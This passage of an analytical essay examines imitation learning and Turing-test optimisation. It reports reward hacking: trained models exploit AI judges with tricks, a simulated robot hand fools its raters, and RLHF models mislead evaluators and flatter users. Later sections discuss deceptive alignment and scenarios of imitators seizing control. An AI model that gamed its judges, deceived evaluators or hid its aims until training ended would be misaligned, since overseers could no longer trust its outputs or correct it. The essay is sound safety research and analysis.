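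A critic of the block-stacking example suggested the *Wasserstein distance*, which takes account of how different two behaviours are. It is the least total change needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between very different behaviours counts for more. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) points out that, unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance is defined even when the two distributions don't overlap.

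Suppose that quick and slow success are a distance of 1 apart, and that failure is a distance of 10 from both. A robot that always fails is 9.5 from the person, while one that succeeds slowly 95% of the time is only 0.95 away. This ranking is much closer to what people want, although the robot still has to fail as often as the person does, in 5% of its attempts. If it never failed, its distance would rise to 1.45.

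But the result depends on the costs. Suppose instead that the cost is the difference in seconds, and that a failure takes two seconds. A failure is then one second away from the person's usual three, while a slow success is seven seconds away, so the robot should again always fail. The Wasserstein distance gives the right answer only if someone has already decided that success matters more than speed.

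### Is good prediction enough?

Michael Cohen, lead author on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, doesn't see why a good approximation of ideal prediction would fall short. He accepts that an imitator might behave like the robot if it had too few examples or predicted badly, but he expects it to learn every human ability it is capable of learning. He also thinks that wanting the imitator simply to get the task done amounts to wishing for a safe, generally capable AI.

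Cohen is right that preferring slow success to failure goes beyond imitation. Imitation is appealing partly because nobody has to define the task, and saying that the robot should finish the pile starts to define it.

His confidence in prediction is reasonable when the imitator only lacks data, but some learners cannot reproduce an expert's behaviour however much data or computation they have. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies these learners. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not get that far. Such a learner will have to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it must try things out to discover which ones are serious. Their method measures how serious mistakes are by the worst case over a set of possible goals, such as keeping to the centre of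 a lane and obeying speed limits when driving, so somebody still has to choose the set.

Christiano suggests the person could operate the machine by remote control, which would limit the demonstrations to movements the machine can make. This would solve the problem of a slow arm, but the person may also have information that the machine lacks. In that case, he says, the machine can predict what the person would do given only its own sensor readings.

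Such a prediction averages over all the situations that look the same to the machine. Suppose a person always steers away from a hole that the machine can't see, and the hole is equally often on the left and on the right. The machine's best prediction is that the person turns each way half the time. If it acts on that prediction, it falls into the hole on half of its attempts. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) calls the shortfall in such cases an "irreducible imitation gap".

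The machine would do better to stop and look for the hole, but it can't learn this from someone who can already see it. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that answer questions about pictures. A teacher model saw a close-up of the relevant detail, while the student model that imitated it saw the whole picture and had a zoom tool. The student learned to answer straight away, as the teacher did. It used the zoom tool less, and its rate of wrongly answering "yes" rose by 8.6 percentage points.

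### Imitating a person who has AI assistants

Christiano has since explained that *Against mimicry* was mostly about imitating a person who has help from AI, which is harder than imitating a person alone. He proposes this target because people do some tasks badly, such as directly controlling a robot's movements. One AI could carry out the basic movements while a person decided what to do next, and developers could train another AI to imitate the two together.

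The developers could then repeat the process, with the new AI assisting the person. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that imitation could in this way lead to abilities far beyond those of any unaided person.

But the target gets harder to match in every round. If a model imitates an unaided person perfectly, its successor must imitate that person working with several copies of the model, and eventually a successor will lack the capacity to do so. Even a machine that people could never distinguish from an ordinary human would then, like the block-stacking robot, be unable to imitate its target exactly.

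Christiano's fallback is to have the machine maximise a score, either for its results or for how well a rater thinks its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible, but maximisation has its own problems, so he also wants to repair imitation.

### Meeting halfway

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a repair in which the person changes the demonstration to make it easier to copy. It adapts the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues to three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI that learns to imitate him, and Eva is another AI, which acts as the discriminator. They repeat the following steps:

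1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, such as writing a clear explanation of something.
2. Eva examines the two results and guesses which is Hugh's.
3. Training adjusts Eva to guess better, and adjusts Arthur to produce results that Eva attributes to Hugh.
4. Hugh changes his method so that Eva attributes his results to Arthur, but he must still complete the task.

The game ends when Eva can't tell the results apart, or when neither Hugh nor Arthur can find a way to look more like the other.

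In the blocks example, Eva would soon learn that only Hugh finishes in three seconds. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds, which Arthur can match. Because Arthur could now copy Hugh exactly, doing so would be best under every distance, and Arthur could no longer do well by always failing.

Christiano also gives the example of a video game in which Hugh, the human player, sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. If Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human, the AI may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as Hugh in other ways. Hugh can avoid this by no longer collecting stars and getting his points in other ways. If the AI's style of play is hard for a person to copy, Hugh could use an AI assistant that carries out instructions such as "move to point X".

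Arthur can learn a task this way only if the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do it, meaning each can do it in a way that Eva can't distinguish from the other's. The intersection can be weaker than either of them. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move.

Christiano considers the case where Arthur fails to learn a task. Hugh always completes the task, and Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur. Her judgments divide the ways of completing the task into a set H, which she attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which she attributes to Arthur. Hugh hasn't found a way to succeed within A, and Arthur hasn't found one within H. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn any division that separates Hugh and Arthur in this way.

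Cohen objected that this seems to combine the worst of both approaches, or at least to do no better than imitation. Arthur does learn nothing that Hugh can't do, but in the block example, meeting halfway produces a robot that stacks the blocks, while plain imitation produces one that always fails.

The method depends heavily on Eva's ability to tell a good explanation from fluent nonsense. Eva also has to account for Arthur's earlier strategies, because training Eva only against the latest one could make the two cycle through the same strategies. Hugh needs to understand what Eva is looking for, through detailed feedback, explanations or inspection of the model. A more perceptive Eva isn't always better, because the intersection shrinks if Eva notices quirks that are irrelevant to the task and that neither player can hide.

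Researchers have tried related ideas with an AI model in Hugh's place. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing et al., 2024) trained a teacher that saw more than its student, and subtracted the KL divergence between their actions from the teacher's reward. In one maze, the student couldn't distinguish safe paths from lava. A teacher trained without this penalty took a route through the maze that the student couldn't copy, while the penalised teacher took a longer route around the outside, which the student copied easily.

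Mammadov and colleagues object that this penalty alters the original task and needs careful tuning. They instead restrict the teacher to information the student could also get from its own observations. Both methods rely on retraining the teacher automatically, whereas a human demonstrator would have to work out what the machine can copy. Christiano suspects that researchers already do this informally, since they tend to choose tasks and demonstrations their systems can manage.

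### Knowing too much

A machine can also fail to match people because it is too capable, like Turing's machine, which had to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. A robot that stacks blocks too quickly can wait, but it is harder for a machine to hold back knowledge.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies language models that play schoolchildren so that teachers can practise on them. Each simulated child has a profile that lists what the child knows and gets wrong. The paper examines 130 conversations in which the model departed from its profile at least once. In three lessons, 37%, 67% and 55% of the departures were cases where the model showed knowledge or used methods that the child shouldn't have had. The sample includes only conversations with departures, so it doesn't show how often models make such slips in general.

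The researchers then repeated some of the teachers' questions that had led to slips. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat, the model from the original conversations, slipped again 62% of the time when given the question alone, and between 70% and 90% when the question came with a conversation, so a short quiz would have made the imitation look better than it was. More capable models generally slipped less often, but giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it slightly more likely to slip during a conversation.

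*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the "competence paradox" and argues that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so its expertise still shapes its reasoning when it plays a beginner. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the knowledge from the model instead of telling the model to hide it.

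## What happens when a human verdict is optimised

A machine that cannot match people exactly may still learn to convince its human judges. Their verdict is an attractive target because developers don't have to define human-likeness first. But the verdict is only a proxy for human-likeness, and training reinforces whatever makes a favourable verdict more likely, including exploiting the judges' mistakes. Programmers exploited such mistakes by hand long before machine learning automated the process.

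### Programs built for the judges

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest from 1991 to 2019, rewarded the maker of the program that judges found most human. Joseph Weintraub entered PC Therapist in the first contest and chose "whimsical conversation" as the program's subject. Each judge talked with it for about seven minutes, and five of the ten took it for a human.

Shieber, a referee at the contest, explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* why Weintraub's choice of whimsical conversation was clever. Whimsical conversation is a style, not a subject, so when the program talked nonsense, it did what Weintraub had advertised. If a reply happened to fit, a judge could treat it as a sign of a human mind. Shieber later asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but both this and his second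 suggestion broke the rule against judges using "trickery or guile".

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY had benefited from a similar choice in the 1970s. It played a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists who read its conversations did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. Paranoid people often ignore questions or change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, mocked the result by proposing to simulate a patient who never responded, using a typewriter with no computer attached.

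Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win and blamed the contest, which he said "rewards cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1492. The first winner puts springs on his shoes, and for the next 25 years everyone builds bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the wing. He thought changing the rules wouldn't help, since any test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks. Later events support him, since the language models that pass today learned by predicting huge amounts of human text, a method the Loebner Prize did little to develop.

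From 1995 the organisers let judges talk about anything. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the rules also controlled typing speeds, so that programs would not give themselves away by typing too fast. Entrants then changed their tricks. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, expressed strong opinions about an event at the White House the night before. An Australian program played a 14-year-old girl stranded on an island who had gone online to ask for rescue.

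Eugene Goostman's designers chose a similar character. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, thought people would expect a 13-year-old boy to know some things but not everything. The designers gave the boy a home in Odesa, a guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program replied somewhere between two and four, perhaps three, and asked what he did for a living. It gave almost the same answer about an ant. A few evasions like these can fill much of a five-minute test.

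GPT-4.5 reached a 73% win rate with a persona prompt that, like these characters, lowers the interrogator's expectations. The prompt describes a shy young person who writes very little and doesn't pretend to know much. GPT-4.5 can also hold a real conversation, which Goostman could not, so the character accounts for less of its success. Still, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that such passes only show that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, one in which people judge badly.

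### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A remedy for one may not fix another.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because choosing the highest score also selects for luck and other errors in the measure. Suppose a developer tries 20 persona prompts and plays 100 games with each. The prompts' true win rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and luck adds an error of about the same size. The prompt with the best results will typically show a win rate of about 53%, but its true rate will be about 47%, so the developer will think the machine has passed when it is still below chance.

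Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, because a developer can estimate the error and discount the score accordingly. Both can be true, because discounting corrects the developer's expectations without making the measure exact. Playing new games with the chosen prompt, as Jones and Bergen did, removes the luck but not the errors that the new judges share with the old ones, such as believing that anyone who uses slang is human.

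In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. People tend to write shorter messages than chatbots do, so brevity is a good sign of a human in the messages judges usually see. A machine that is always rewarded for being briefer will end up answering every question in one word, which hardly anyone does. The list of human-like traits in *HAL* has this problem, because its highest possible score is far above the scores of real conversations.

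*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. People make typos because they type quickly and their fingers slip. If a program adds random typos to a finished reply, typos no longer indicate a human. This is true even if the program matches the human rate exactly, because adding typos doesn't make it more like a person in any other way.

The *adversarial* form involves someone else with different aims. Suppose a website has 1,000 human users and 100 spam bots, and removes accounts that don't sound human. If 90% of the people and 10% of the bots pass the check, bots make up about 1% of the remaining accounts. A spammer who learns how the check works might rewrite the bots so that 95% pass. Bots would then make up almost 10% of the remaining accounts, even though the check and the people haven't changed.

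The damage any of these does depends on the size of the judge's largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare and Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If very large errors are more common than equally large values of the goal, the effect can be strong, and among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also treats the law as a matter of degree.

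A judge who makes rare errors can be useful when a machine chooses among ten replies but useless when it chooses among 10,000. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that the judge finds irresistibly human, and that the judge is otherwise sensible. If the machine writes ten replies and sends the one the judge likes best, it will send one with the odd phrase only about 1% of the time, and the other choices will be improvements. If it writes 1,000 replies, it will send one with the phrase about 63% of the time, and with 10,000 it will almost always do so.

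### Recent experiments with AI judges

Training optimises a verdict much harder than a person does by choosing between a few prompts. Gandhi and colleagues trained models on a judge's scores for how closely a reply matched the real one. The scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 for models that replied directly and 1.8 for models that reasoned first, but the models won none of their comparisons with people. The models that reasoned first also became much worse at predicting what people really say, so reasoning helped them exploit the judge.

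The models found several ways to do this. Some repeated the other speaker's last words or asked needless questions. Some put alternative replies in brackets, so that one of them might match. The researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models found new ones.

Before using their judge, Gandhi and colleagues had checked it against a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The two sets of scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 across 100 samples, and Opus's scores had a similar correlation with human ratings of 50 samples. Correlations of this size leave plenty of room for error, and the samples could not include tricks the models had yet to discover. A judge can therefore agree fairly well with people about ordinary replies and still be a bad target for optimisation.

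That judge scored similarity, not whether a reply came from a human. When Zhang and colleagues trained their companion chatbot in *Echo-N1*, they first had leading language models judge whether a person or a machine had written each reply, and used the answers as the reward. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became stranger. The researchers suggest that because developers train such models to be helpful and harmless, the models haven't learned to recognise human speech well.

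Wang and colleagues had more success with a judge that compared each generated reply with the real person's, although models in their early runs also exploited it. Their final model did better than one trained on prediction, both with human judges and with an AI judge not used in training. They still warn that a model might learn to exploit its judge's blind spots instead of becoming more human-like.

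Human approval has the same weakness as an AI judge's score. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs. Models trained on such preferences sometimes agree with users at the expense of the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users so much that it became unreliable. Approving of a reply is different from judging that a human wrote it, and flattery can make a machine seem less human. But in both cases, training rewards what the judges like, whether or not the developers wanted it.

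### The earlier evidence

These results continue a line of research that began with much weaker systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which they preferred. Human judgement worked very well as a target. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviour.

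OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand trained with the same approach to grasp an object had instead learned to move between the object and the camera. To the judges, it appeared to be holding the object. Training reinforced whatever the judges approved, so the hand could learn to deceive them without any understanding of deception.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured how such failures grow. The researchers used one model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained a second model to imitate those scores, then optimised a language model to score highly on the second model. This let them track how the first model's scores changed as the second model's scores rose.

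The true score rose at first, then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained language model and the original one, the change in the true score was approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the imitation judge and how much data it learned from. The true score peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value when d is e (about 2.7) times as large. The KL divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one, which on this curve is everything after the peak.

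Methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the truth, and found that the same formula fitted the results.

Neither experiment covers every form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial form, because their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models. Models are far more capable now, so this warning matters more than it did in 2022.

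By 2024 researchers were finding similar effects with real people as evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained with an ordinary, imperfect reward to answer questions and write programs became more convincing but no more correct, and they persuaded evaluators even when they were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test, and found fewer side effects. Evaluators became more confident about the programs, and their confidence was better justified. On the questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because nothing in the training had encouraged convincing explanations.

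The comparison suggests that the reward caused the trouble, not training itself. It also suggests that human-likeness has an advantage over most other goals, because the organiser of a Turing test always knows which witness is the human, while nobody may know whether a long answer to a difficult question is right.

### Why the target moves

All these experiments had a fixed standard of success, but people's idea of a human changes as they learn more about machines. Take the earlier example, in which 30% of people use slang in a short chat. An interrogator may believe that slang is a sign of a human or, after meeting enough chatty machines, that it is a sign of a machine. The machine's win rate depends on both its own behaviour and this belief:

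| Machine's use of slang | Interrogator thinks slang is human | Interrogator thinks slang is mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35% | 65% |
| In 30% of chats, as people do | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 85% | 15% |

Suppose interrogators start out treating slang as a sign of a human. A machine that maximises its win rate will always use slang and win 85% of its games. Once interrogators notice that the machine always uses it, the win rate falls to 15%. Developers can then train the machine never to use slang, which raises the win rate to 65% until interrogators learn to treat slang as a sign of a human again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Only a machine that uses slang as often as people do gets results that don't depend on what interrogators believe about slang.

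Real clues change in much the same way, as answer length did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Judges could now learn to suspect very short messages without apostrophes, and prompt writers could then choose a different style for the next persona.

Developers can learn faster than the people judging their machines. A developer can run thousands of simulated games in a day and see the result of each one. People seldom find out whether a stranger online was a machine, so they have few chances to correct a mistaken belief about how to spot one. Even in Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators got no feedback between rounds. A machine can therefore exploit a mistaken belief for a long time before people abandon it.

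### Stronger judges and judges with help

The most obvious remedy is a more accurate judge. The tricks that fooled Gandhi and colleagues' small judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, and Wang and colleagues got good results with a judge more than 100 times the size of that small one. However, Gandhi and colleagues didn't train a model against Claude Opus 4.5. They only tested it on tricks that had evolved to fool the small judge, and a model trained against it might have found others.

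A model can also be generally capable and still do this task badly. The leading models in *Echo-N1* were strong at most things but still rewarded strange replies. Even after careful work on its instructions, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of style and of a speaker's intentions correlated at only about 0.35 with human ratings.

A human judge could also have help, such as a detection program or a second model that flags suspicious passages. Indirect evidence suggests this would work. Classifiers find differences that people overlook, so a person with a classifier should be harder to fool than a person alone. But training a machine to get past both the person and the detector will push it towards text that both of them miss.

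### Judges kept out of training

Developers can keep some judges out of training and use them only to check the result. Wang and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 360 people. On a sample of 50 people from each setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human judges both found the version trained on a judge's verdict hardest to distinguish from the real person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually at least as accurate as the human majority.

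This is good evidence that the improvement was not just a trick that worked on one judge. But if two judges share a mistake, both will approve of a machine that exploits it. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the trained model's chat messages an average of about 4.3 on a scale where 4 means the real and generated messages seem equally human. Human judges also picked the model's messages more than half the time. A developer who looks only for higher scores would count this as success, although the judges found the model's messages more human than those of the people it was imitating.

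A separate judge also loses its independence if developers consult it too often. If they train 50 versions and release the one it rates highest, they have optimised against it, and regressional Goodhart applies. They need new judges for the final test.

The best check may be a measure that doesn't depend on a verdict, such as the probability a model assigns to real human replies. Gandhi and colleagues recorded this probability for their models, and it fell while the judge's scores rose. A developer who tracked both numbers would know early on that something was wrong.

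### Retraining the judge

In the slang example, if the judge keeps learning, every kind of exaggeration eventually stops helping the machine. Adversarial training is based on this idea. Against a perfect discriminator, the machine could do no better than to match people exactly. Adversarial training can also use the organiser's advantage, because the discriminator learns from the true answers rather than from anyone's impressions.

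Retraining the discriminator made Gul and colleagues' simulated user much harder for other detectors to recognise, but a detector trained specifically on that model could still recognise it easily. Retraining had removed the differences that the discriminator detected but left others.

The judge also needs the right examples. Zhang and colleagues kept the strange replies that had fooled their first judges and used them to test later ones. This takes little effort and helps avoid repeating a mistake, but it can't protect against a new one. The judge must also keep recognising old tricks, or the machine can return to them.

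Retraining human judges is much slower. In Zhang and colleagues' study of six language and vision tasks, judges improved with feedback, but more at some tasks than at others. A developer would also have to keep paying judges to learn, while the machine could adapt between sessions.

### Limiting the optimisation

If the true score rises before it falls, developers can stop optimising near the peak. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had defined the true score themselves. A developer who wants human-likeness has no such score and has to estimate the peak by bringing in new judges at intervals.

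Another common method is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues included a small penalty of this kind, measured from a model that had already learned to predict people's messages. Such a penalty preserves much of what a good imitation of people got right, but it would also preserve an ordinary chatbot's habits if training started from one.

*Embedded Agency* suggests this should help because typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimising too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. One way to use this idea is to have the machine write many replies and send one at random from the 10% that the judge likes best. No reply can then become more than ten times as common as it was in the original model. If one reply in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the judge, at most about one in 100 of the replies sent will do so. The improvement is smaller,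 however, because the machine no longer always sends the best reply.

Limits on a single trait are less dependable. Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length, because models often exploit a preference for longer answers. This didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Gandhi and colleagues' reward for length led to other tricks. Wang and colleagues penalised replies only when they were much longer or shorter than the real one. They didn't have these problems, but they also used a stronger judge and capped the reward.

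### Aiming at 50%

A developer could also stop rewarding the machine once it wins half of its games, because the further its win rate rises above half, the more reliably someone could identify it by reversing the interrogators' verdicts. This works perfectly in the slang example, since against interrogators who trust slang, the machine wins exactly half of its games only if it uses slang in 30% of chats, as people do.

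Training a machine to win 50% of its games may not make it human-like when interrogators look at more than one trait. Suppose that half of them treat only slang as a sign of a human, and the other half only typos. People use slang in 30% of chats and make typos in 40%. A machine that uses slang in 60% of chats and makes typos in 10% will win 65% of its games against the first group and 35% against the second. It wins 50% on average, even though it uses slang more often than people do and makes fewer typos.

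Developers can remedy this by aiming for 50% separately for each group of judges and each kind of question. The more groups and questions they include, the fewer ways a machine has to offset one mistake with another. If every possible judge were at 50%, the machine would be indistinguishable in the strict sense. But this target requires many more games, because each group needs enough of them to give a precise result.

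Wang and colleagues' cap works on a similar principle. Setting it at the neutral score might have prevented the overshoot in their chat results, but it would not have stopped the model from seeming neutral for the wrong reasons.

### When a verdict is a good enough target

Optimising a verdict works best when the verdict is all the developer wants. A developer who needs customers to accept short replies about deliveries can reward acceptance and check the result with new customers. It doesn't matter much if the machine would fail a closer inspection. The developer will have to repeat the check as customers' expectations change.

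If the goal is real likeness, a verdict is safer as a small correction to a model that already predicts people well than as the whole objective. The judge should learn from the true answers and from the machine's latest outputs. Developers also need a measure that isn't used in training, such as the probability the model assigns to real human replies, and they need to stop training when the judges are guessing. These precautions mainly address detectable errors and offer little protection if the machine can find flaws that neither the judge nor the separate measure reveals.

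Training on a human verdict is also more useful when the model still has room to improve. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it helped on Reddit, where the starting model was less convincing than real people, but overshot in chat, where the starting model was already close to 50%.

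## Is a system that cannot be told from a human safe?

People who want human-like machines for the sake of safety need more than a favourable verdict from judges. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced *imitation learners*, which are machines trained to copy people, would probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument is short:

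1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans would accept human extinction if they did.
2. A machine that gained total control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a human.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably be hard to tell from a human.
4. Therefore, an advanced imitation learner will probably not cause human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who predicts the opposite should carefully justify every step. Their conclusion is only about extinction. People lie, steal and start wars, and a perfect imitation of them might do the same.

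Suppose a judge could see everything a machine ever did and everything that followed from it, and the best such judge had a distinguishing advantage of ε. Putting the machine in a person's place could then raise the probability of any event by at most ε. If ε is zero, the machine is exactly as safe as the person. But if ε is 0.01, which would be an excellent result in any Turing test, the machine could still add one percentage point to the chance of extinction.

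### Replacing everyone

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the whole of society. It assumes that any person could have a machine copy that no detector can tell from the original, even given a year of their behaviour in many moods and conditions. The detector can be any combination of people and machines that uses at most 10³⁰ computing operations.

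If the people who run the world were replaced one at a time by indistinguishable copies, starting with the US president, no single replacement could noticeably change what happened to the world, because the rest of the world would then have detected the copy. Replacing everyone should therefore lead to the same range of outcomes as leaving people in charge. The post counts an AI as aligned if it achieves this.

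The proof does not account for small differences adding up. Suppose each replacement raises the probability of a disaster by one in a billion, an increase nobody could detect. Eight billion replacements could then make the disaster certain. The proof holds only if the copies are exact or differ by far less than any detector could find.

Most of the comments under the post raise another problem, that a machine could behave like a human during a test and differently afterwards. One commenter compares this to a bank that tests whether job applicants are trustworthy. If an applicant passes and later robs the bank, the commenter argues, it makes no sense to say that the applicant failed the test, because the test was meant to identify untrustworthy people before it mattered. The post's author replies that the strong Turing test is a mathematical property, like a building's centre of mass, rather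 than a test anyone carries out, and that a machine lacks this property if it ever stops behaving like its original.

The author and the commenter are both right, but about different claims. A machine that cannot be told from a human would be as safe as the human it imitates, almost by definition. Passing an actual test is only evidence that a machine has this property.

### Situations that no test has covered

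Turing test results are weakest as evidence about rare events. Suppose a machine behaves exactly like a human except in one conversation in 10,000, when it does something terrible. An examiner who reads 1,000 of its conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing this. If the machine then has a million conversations a day, it will do something terrible about 100 times a day. More testing helps only if the tests include the situation that matters, and no Turing test has given a machine the chance to take total control over humanity.

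Cohen and Hutter rely mainly on how the machine learns. People on Earth produced its training data, so a good learner should come to prefer that explanation of the data and keep predicting human behavior when circumstances change.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, proves a more exact result for an idealised imitator. If an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator acting the whole time, the proof gives an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator acting instead, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing. The imitator asks the demonstrator what to do when it is unsure, and its questions quickly become rarer. While it is learning, such an imitator would be easy to tell from a human because it keeps stopping to ask for help, and its safety depends on those interruptions.

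### Three ways an imitator might go wrong

Two machines that behave alike can work quite differently inside, as Block's table showed. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator might cause extinction. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator takes over to pursue its own goals.

In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger suggested that "do X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". An imitator might therefore model some of the people in its training data as acting optimally, and act optimally itself. The optimal way to achieve a goal could involve taking control of everyone's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator's model has to fit all its data, and that the hypothesis that people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few is needlessly complicated. They add that nobody has ever pursued a goal by taking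 over the world, so even very thorough human work is easy to tell from optimal behaviour. This is a good answer for situations that resemble the training data, but in new situations the data may not determine which hypothesis is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a machine that can simulate a person making plans must itself be able to plan. Its planner might then find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting people requires only the planning that people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy. They also point out that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. A planner might work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but nothing happens unless some part of the system sends them. This second reply depends on how developers use the machine, because if they let it send emails, it can carry out plans.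 Even then, a good imitator's plans would be the kind that people make.

The hardest argument to settle is about *deceptive alignment*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Applied to imitation, the argument is that training might produce a network in which one part has its own goals and understands that training will alter it if the network predicts people badly. That part would therefore let the network imitate people accurately until training ends, then pursue its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and their examples involved reinforcement learning.

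Cohen and Hutter give two main replies. The first is that such a part would exist only because it helped the network predict people. It may need to know a lot about the world, since the people it predicts live there, but it doesn't need to believe that its own choices affect the world or that anything follows once the prediction is complete. The second is that this part's only useful work during training would be to approve accurate predictions made by the rest of the network, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the part with something simpler or give it a more useful function.

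They admit that the second reply is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design. The reply is harder to apply if the same parameters both predict people and pursue the separate aim. The two replies make deceptive alignment look unlikely in a system that only learns to predict, but they don't establish how quickly training would remove a part that pursues a separate aim, or whether it always would. Behavioural tests can't settle this, because a deceptive network and one that only predicts would both pass them. Researchers would need to examine the network's internal workings or understand much better what training produces.

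### People with unusual power

Grilo (2024) shared an early version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title. In the debate about Cohen and Hutter's argument there, one critic accepted the conclusion but objected to the first premise. The critic argued that no human has ever controlled all of humanity because none has been able to, so we can't learn from history what people would do if they could.

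A defender of the paper replied that few people would want such control, because extra wealth brings less and less benefit. Someone who received $10 million would have little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion, and someone who wiped out humanity would also lose their family and friends. The critic thought at least 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and keep it. Another commenter said that some extremists want most people dead. The defender answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, and that most people who call for a smaller population would not kill anyone.

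The objection weakens only half of the premise. History gives us little reason to trust people with total control, but it is still plausible that very few would choose extinction. The critic expected imitators to be safe mainly because imitating people is unlikely to give a machine godlike powers.

That protection weakens if developers use imitators in ways no person can match. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* recommends having a faithful simulation of a person do research on AI alignment, and running the simulation faster as technology advances. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would live through almost three years every day, and no training data shows how a person behaves after a few months at that speed.

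The risk also depends on the number of copies. Suppose a faithful imitation of a powerful person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. A million independent copies would have a 63% chance of causing at least one in a year. But copies of the same person may not be independent, since a situation that leads one into a serious mistake may do the same to the rest.

### Prediction followed by reinforcement learning

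Cohen and Hutter limit their argument to systems trained only to imitate. They contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They think a sufficiently competent agent of this kind could plausibly cause extinction.

Developers use both methods to train current language models. They first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions and complete tasks. Cohen and Hutter's argument may apply to the model after the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the finished model.

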